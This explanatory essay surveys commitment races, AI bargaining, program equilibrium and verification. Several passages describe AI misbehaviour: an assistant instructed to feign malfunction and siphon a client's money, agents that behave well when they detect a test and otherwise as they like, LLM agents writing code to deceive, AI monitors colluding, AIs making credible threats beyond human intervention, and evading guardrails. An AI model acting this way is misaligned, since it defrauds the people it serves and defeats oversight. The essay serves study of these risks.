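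The baron gains 10 by committing to blackmail if she has not yet committed and loses 100 if she has. If waiting would get him nothing, he should commit as long as he thinks there is less than a 1 in 11 chance that she has already committed. If each of them is 95 per cent sure of being first, both will commit and both will lose 100.

An agent can commit "ahead" of another even if it does so later by the clock. Kokotajlo describes agents who learn about each other on their own subjective timelines, and who give way to whatever commitments they have learned about by the time they choose. Suppose the baron wrote his program in 2020, and it reads the countess's code before picking a tactic. She fixes her policy of refusing in 2030 without considering what he might do, and his program reads it in 2031. Her commitment still comes first in the relevant sense, because only his choice depends on the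 other's. In Armstrong's original case, the baron reveals or keeps silent only after the countess has acted, yet he wins because she treats his tactic as fixed.

The race is therefore mainly about whose reasoning depends on whose. Binding still matters, because a countess who decides to refuse without considering the baron may reconsider when his threat arrives, which would make her choice depend on his. A binding edit to her code prevents this by stopping what she later learns from changing her decision, but it deters him only if he reads it before committing himself.

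Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. He resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, but was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but, fortunately for everyone, couldn't credibly commit to it.

Even agents who only want to protect themselves from bullies can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit early to punishing unreasonable demands, but with different theories of what is reasonable. Suppose they have to divide ten units of something, the second AI can use only five, and neither gets anything if they fight. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets five units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, so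 the first gets about 6.7 units and the second about 3.3. If each has committed to the theory that favours it, they will demand a total of about 11.7 units, and each will regard the other's demand as bullying.

Kokotajlo argues that threats and costly fights, though fairly rare among people, might not be rare among AIs. An AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and could prove it more easily than a person can. Some AIs might also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He wasn't certain that this would be a serious problem, but by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

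### Ways to avoid or soften a race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to apparent commitments. Suppose two people have to divide $10, and one commits to demanding $6. The other thinks $5 is fair and accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by committing, however early.

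We can apply this to the baron. If the countess pays with a probability just below 10/11, blackmail earns him slightly less than 0 on average, so a baron who reads her policy and cares about his payoff won't threaten her. If a baron threatens her regardless, she loses about 18 points on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. This policy is better than paying everyone if fewer than about 55 per cent of barons threaten regardless, whereas always refusing is better than paying everyone only if fewer than 10 per cent do. But once she has received a threat, she would lose only 10 by paying for certain, so something has to make her keep to a policy of sometimes refusing.

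Kokotajlo largely agreed and thought agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases safely, but he was less confident that the AIs people build would. A commenter who had helped develop updateless decision theory doubted that anyone knew how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Another commenter pointed out that the person demanding $6 may be just as determined not to compromise, for fear of losing bargaining power in other negotiations. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve.

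*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post from February 2024, argues that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments because of "trapped priors" and failures to coordinate. An agent has a trapped prior if it keeps acting on an early belief that later evidence should have overturned. For example, the countess might commit to always refusing because she thinks only 1 per cent of barons would threaten her anyway. If the true figure is 50 per cent, she loses 50 points per baron instead of 10.

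She could avoid this by adopting a policy that lets her change course if she learns that such barons are common. But then barons would have a reason to become that kind of blackmailer, or to look like one, because either would give her the evidence that makes her change course.

Another idea is to commit before learning too much about the other side. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted on 12 April 2025, originally argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other party until it had committed. Its author became less certain the next day and by 16 April had found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Kokotajlo has suggested, less drastically, that AIs could study bargaining in general and put off thinking about what particular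 adversaries might do.

Filip Sondej's Boomerang protocol, posted on LessWrong in 2023, adds a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on what the others decide. If the baron and the countess had both used the protocol, they could have noticed that their commitments were incompatible. But the delay can start new races, and it doesn't restrain an agent that refuses to use the protocol.

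Conditional commitments can remove the need for anyone to go first. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that in a prisoner's dilemma, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation, because the other still does better by defecting. But if each player can commit to cooperating on condition that the other makes a matching commitment, mutual cooperation becomes stable.

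But the baron's threat to reveal the affair only if the countess refuses is also a conditional commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that enabling AI agents to make credible commitments may also let them make credible threats. A threat carried out by an AI may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to leave the decision to the AI. This could be disastrous if the AI responds to a false alarm. Commitments can also go wrong without any threat, as with Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some people blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

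More recent work tries to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would have been without them. For instance, the two AIs with different ideas of fairness might agree that if their demands clash, they will take three units each and give up the other four, instead of fighting and getting nothing. The agreement would help only if they kept making the same demands. But an AI that expects three units after a clash has less to lose by asking for too much, so the agreement could make clashes more common.

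## An AI agent whose choices others can simulate

The baron in the blackmail story could run the countess's program for free, as often as he liked. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers someone who has to pay to run another agent's code and may decide not to. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that earns no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told it to defect, by pretending to malfunction while it siphons off all $150,000.

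Bobble shares part of the assistant's source code to win Alice's trust. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant by running it in a sealed test environment to see whether it will cooperate. The assistant either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't react to being in one. The table gives the gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
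|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice couldn't simulate the assistant, she would leave her money in the bank. She would expect the assistant to defect once she had trusted it, because Bobble would get $150,000 from defection and only $25,000 from cooperation.

### Why some defection remains

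In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice randomises whether to simulate and Bobble randomises whether to cooperate, each with odds that leave the other indifferent. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would then do better to defect. Alice can't simulate every time either, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would be wasting her $7,000.

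Let q be the probability that the assistant defects. In thousands of dollars, trusting it blindly is worth 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q to Alice. Simulating it is worth 25(1 − q) − 7 = 18 − 25q, since she walks away if she sees a defection. These are equal when 100q = 7, so the assistant defects with probability 7/100.

Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Cooperating always earns Bobble $25,000. Defecting earns $150,000 if she doesn't simulate and nothing if she does, for an average of $150,000(1 − s). The two are equal when s = 5/6, so Alice simulates with that probability. On average, she gains $25,000 − 0.07 × $125,000 = $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000.

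If simulation costs c thousand dollars, the same calculation gives q = c/100. Every $1,000 off the price removes one percentage point of defection.

| Cost of simulating | Chance of defection | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **$15,000** | 15% | $6,250 |
| **$7,000** | 7% | $16,250 |
| **$1,000** | 1% | $23,750 |
| **$100** | 0.1% | $24,875 |

If a simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice does better to walk away. Below that, she simulates five times in six at any price, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble's gain also stays at $25,000, so it has no reason to make a $7,000 simulation cheaper. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a limited number of prices where the equilibrium jumps, the simulator's strategy does not change with the cost of simulation, while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly.

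### When someone pays Alice to look

Suppose a consumer charity covers Alice's whole fee and gives her an extra $100 for simulating. Simulating is now her best option whatever the assistant will do. Bobble knows that she will simulate, so it gets $25,000 if it cooperates and nothing if it defects, and it cooperates every time. The outcome is the same as if Bobble had openly and irrevocably told the assistant to cooperate before Alice decided. Kovařík and colleagues show that in all their simulation games, subsidising simulation puts the simulated player in the position of Stackelberg's leader, who commits to an action in full view of the follower.

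This result supports the predictability claim more exactly than any other. Without signing or depositing anything, Bobble does as well as a company that made a public commitment. Unlike the follower's forecast in Bagwell's game, Alice's simulation depends on Bobble's actual choice, so that choice affects her reply.

However, the model assumes that the code Alice runs is the code that will later handle her money. Bobble gives its instruction before she looks and can't change it afterwards. Bobble is therefore already bound, and the subsidy only ensures that Alice sees what it is bound to do.

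### Where simulation falls short of open commitment

When Alice has to pay for simulations herself, a deposit works better. Suppose Bobble puts $130,000 in escrow, to go to Alice if the assistant defects. Defecting would then leave Bobble with $20,000, less than the $25,000 it gets by cooperating. Alice can trust the assistant without simulating it and gain the full $25,000, which is $8,750 more than she gets when simulating costs $7,000. Without the deposit, she spends an average of about $5,830 on simulations, loses $1,170 to theft, and misses $1,750 in profit because the assistant was set to defect.

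Even when simulation is free, the game has more than one equilibrium. In one, Bobble always cooperates and Alice simulates at least five times in six. In another, Bobble always defects and Alice walks away without simulating. Alice has nothing to gain by simulating in this second equilibrium, because she would only see Bobble defect, and Bobble has nothing to gain by cooperating, because Alice wouldn't see it. A similar equilibrium exists when simulation costs $7,000, with Bobble defecting at least 72 per cent of the time.

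Bobble can publish its code, but Alice decides whether to run it, and Bobble doesn't know whether she has. The predictors in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker never face this decision. Kovařík and colleagues point out that decision theorists usually assume the predictor always looks and always responds in the same way.

Simulation can also hurt the player being simulated. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the first wins $1 from the second if the numbers match and pays $1 if they don't. Without simulation, the first player loses 80 cents a round on average. If the first player can simulate the second for free, the first wins every time. Simulation never helps the simulated player in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

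In another game, the simulator is the one made worse off. The simulator picks a row, the other player picks a column, and the simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whichever row is chosen, so the row player ordinarily picks Down and gets 2. But if the row player is going to simulate the column player, the column player can pick Right, knowing that the row player will see this and choose Up. The row player then gets 1 instead of 2. Both outcomes are possible when simulation is free, but only the second is possible when simulation is subsidised.

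Simulation can even hurt both sides. Suppose two people could start a business that would be worth 100 to each of them, and one of them would then protect her share with a four-letter password. If her partner had to guess among the 456,976 possible passwords and would go to prison for a wrong guess, he would leave her money alone. If he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so each of them misses out on the 100. She would gladly let her partner predict that she will work hard, but a simulation would reveal everything else as well.

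### Programs that read each other

In *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and a shared machine runs the programs. Submitting a program is formal pre-commitment in the full sense because it happens before play, it binds the player to whatever program they submitted, since the machine will run it, and the other side's program can read the submitted program as a file.

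The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein's identical CDT programs faced, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both players submit the exact-copy program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of a game played only once, which is impossible when players choose actions directly. The two CDT programs defected, but someone who follows CDT can submit the exact-copy program, because the choice of program affects what the other program does.

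This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player adds even a comment to the code, the other program will defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to all-out war between incompatible cliques. Running the other program to see what it does doesn't solve this, because two programs that each start by running the other will never finish.

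Their own solution, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, no other program can exploit it. But it is hard to see what two FairBots would do against each other, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that settles this. Suppose we can prove the statement "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Löb showed that we can then prove S itself from them. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of S, each FairBot would find in it a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate, making S true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of S,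 and both programs find it and cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although FairBot could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw and describe PrudentBot, which avoids it by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

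Real programs can't search forever, so later versions look only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized this theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also settled what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection.

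Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other. The same swap turns any proof that one cooperates into an equally long proof that the other defects, so the two must act in opposite ways. Because the first never cooperates with a program that defects, the first must defect and the second must cooperate. The second program's code is open and nobody can change it, yet the first can't find a short enough proof that the second cooperates, however high their common limit on proof length. An agent can therefore be bound to cooperate and open to inspection even though the other party can't prove that it will cooperate.

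### If the code can change after inspection

Suppose a player could show the exact-copy program and then run a different one. The opponent's program would inspect the copy and cooperate, and the player would defect and get 3 instead of 2. If both players can do this, both get 1.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version. In their terms, a player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player submits and any action the player might prefer, another program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure-strategy equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. A player has them if it can swap programs after an inspection. A player also has them if its agent is tested but can tell a test from the real thing, because the agent can behave well in the test and do as it likes otherwise.

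Alice would be in the same position if Bobble could replace the assistant after she had simulated it. Every simulation would show cooperation and she would lose every deposit, so she would keep her money in the bank even if somebody paid her to run the simulation. Published code with no guarantee that it will run is only a statement of intent. It might give her some reason to trust Bobble if customers would leave when they caught it cheating, but then the threat of losing them, rather than the code, would bind Bobble.

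A defender of the predictability claim can say that Alice would have foreseen the swap if she had simulated Bobble's managers as well as its software. This is true, but she would then have to predict a whole company. If Bobble can't change the code, she only needs to predict the program, which is much easier.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. They gave each of eight simple programs a signal that removed some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it was facing. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, a signal that removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty led to mutual defection in every equilibrium. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and simulated populations in which more successful programs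 became more common always reached it. When programs required certainty, only complete transparency was enough for cooperation.

Huck and Müller's students lost the benefits of commitment much more gradually as their signals got worse. The sudden jump here is probably due in large part to the fixed level of confidence in each program. Duclaux and colleagues don't see this cooperation as good news, because they worry that AI agents meant to check each other's work could collude instead.

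### What language-model agents do

Until recently, people wrote the programs in these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

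They then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, every agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's current code while it ran. They told some agents simply to score as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

The agents' programs read the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less later, as the agents came to rely on what had happened earlier in the match. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, but this didn't raise their scores much above their opponents'. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents that only maximised their score took over.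 Each program bound its author for only one stage, so past behaviour may have predicted the next stage better than the last program did.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared binding with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. They told each of five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them in two versions, to maximise its own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In some runs, the agents could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what they did. In others, they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. The agents proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators themselves. In the remaining runs, they played repeatedly, either with the same partner or with changing partners whose records they could see.

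In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after the more successful models had displaced the others.

| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Changing partners with visible records** | 23–32% | Not measured |
| **Same partner repeatedly** | 59% | 99% |
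| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

A simple contract shows why this works. In their prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, the contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Without a mechanism, most of the newer models defected every time in most games. This made them about as predictable as agents can be, but their predictability earned them almost nothing. Playing repeatedly with the same partner bound nobody, yet after selection it worked nearly as well as a contract. An agent that expects to meet its partner again has a reason to cooperate, and a contract can provide a reason even if they will never meet again.

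### Hardware that vouches for code

Tennenholtz's players could trust the shared machine, but agents that meet over the internet usually run on computers that their owners control. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of its code. The hardware can then sign a statement, called an attestation, that a program with this fingerprint produced a particular answer.

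Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens them for safety or accuracy. They tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the final answer 100 times, and the checks caught every attempt. Responses were about 34 per cent slower on average, and the computer the system needed cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent.

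Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study its public code to find ways round it. Users also have to trust the company that runs the hardware.

An attestation also covers only one answer, and the owner can load different software before the next. It becomes a commitment only if something depends on it. For example, Alice could keep her savings in an account that accepts instructions only from a program with the right fingerprint. Bobble could still replace the assistant, but the account would reject the replacement's instructions.

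Computer scientists often call such a fingerprint a "cryptographic commitment", a narrower idea than commitment in game theory. The fingerprint stops someone from passing off one piece of software as another, but doesn't oblige them to run either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which agents put a fingerprint of their full software configuration in their messages so that others can check it before working with them.

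Many agents can't yet offer even this much, because they send their questions to a model on another company's servers, and the agent's owner can't attest to what happens there. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers trusted hardware, mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly, and having many computers repeat the work, and concludes that none of them is enough for these agents. Trusted hardware does suit agents that run an open model on their own machines.

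The same hardware lets an AI agent commit to forgetting, which people can hardly do. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider someone selling information. The buyer wants to inspect it before paying but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An AI agent in a sealed environment could inspect the information for the buyer and provably delete it if there is no sale. A promise to ignore the information would be much harder to check. If Bobble didn't want to reveal its code, it could use a similar arrangement to let Alice's agent examine the assistant and take away only the verdict. The protection isn't perfect, since researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring things like memory timing.

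Even if the hardware were perfect, an attestation would only show Alice which program will manage her money. She would still have to work out what that program will do. If this costs her $7,000, she is back in the original game, in which the assistant defects 7% of the time.
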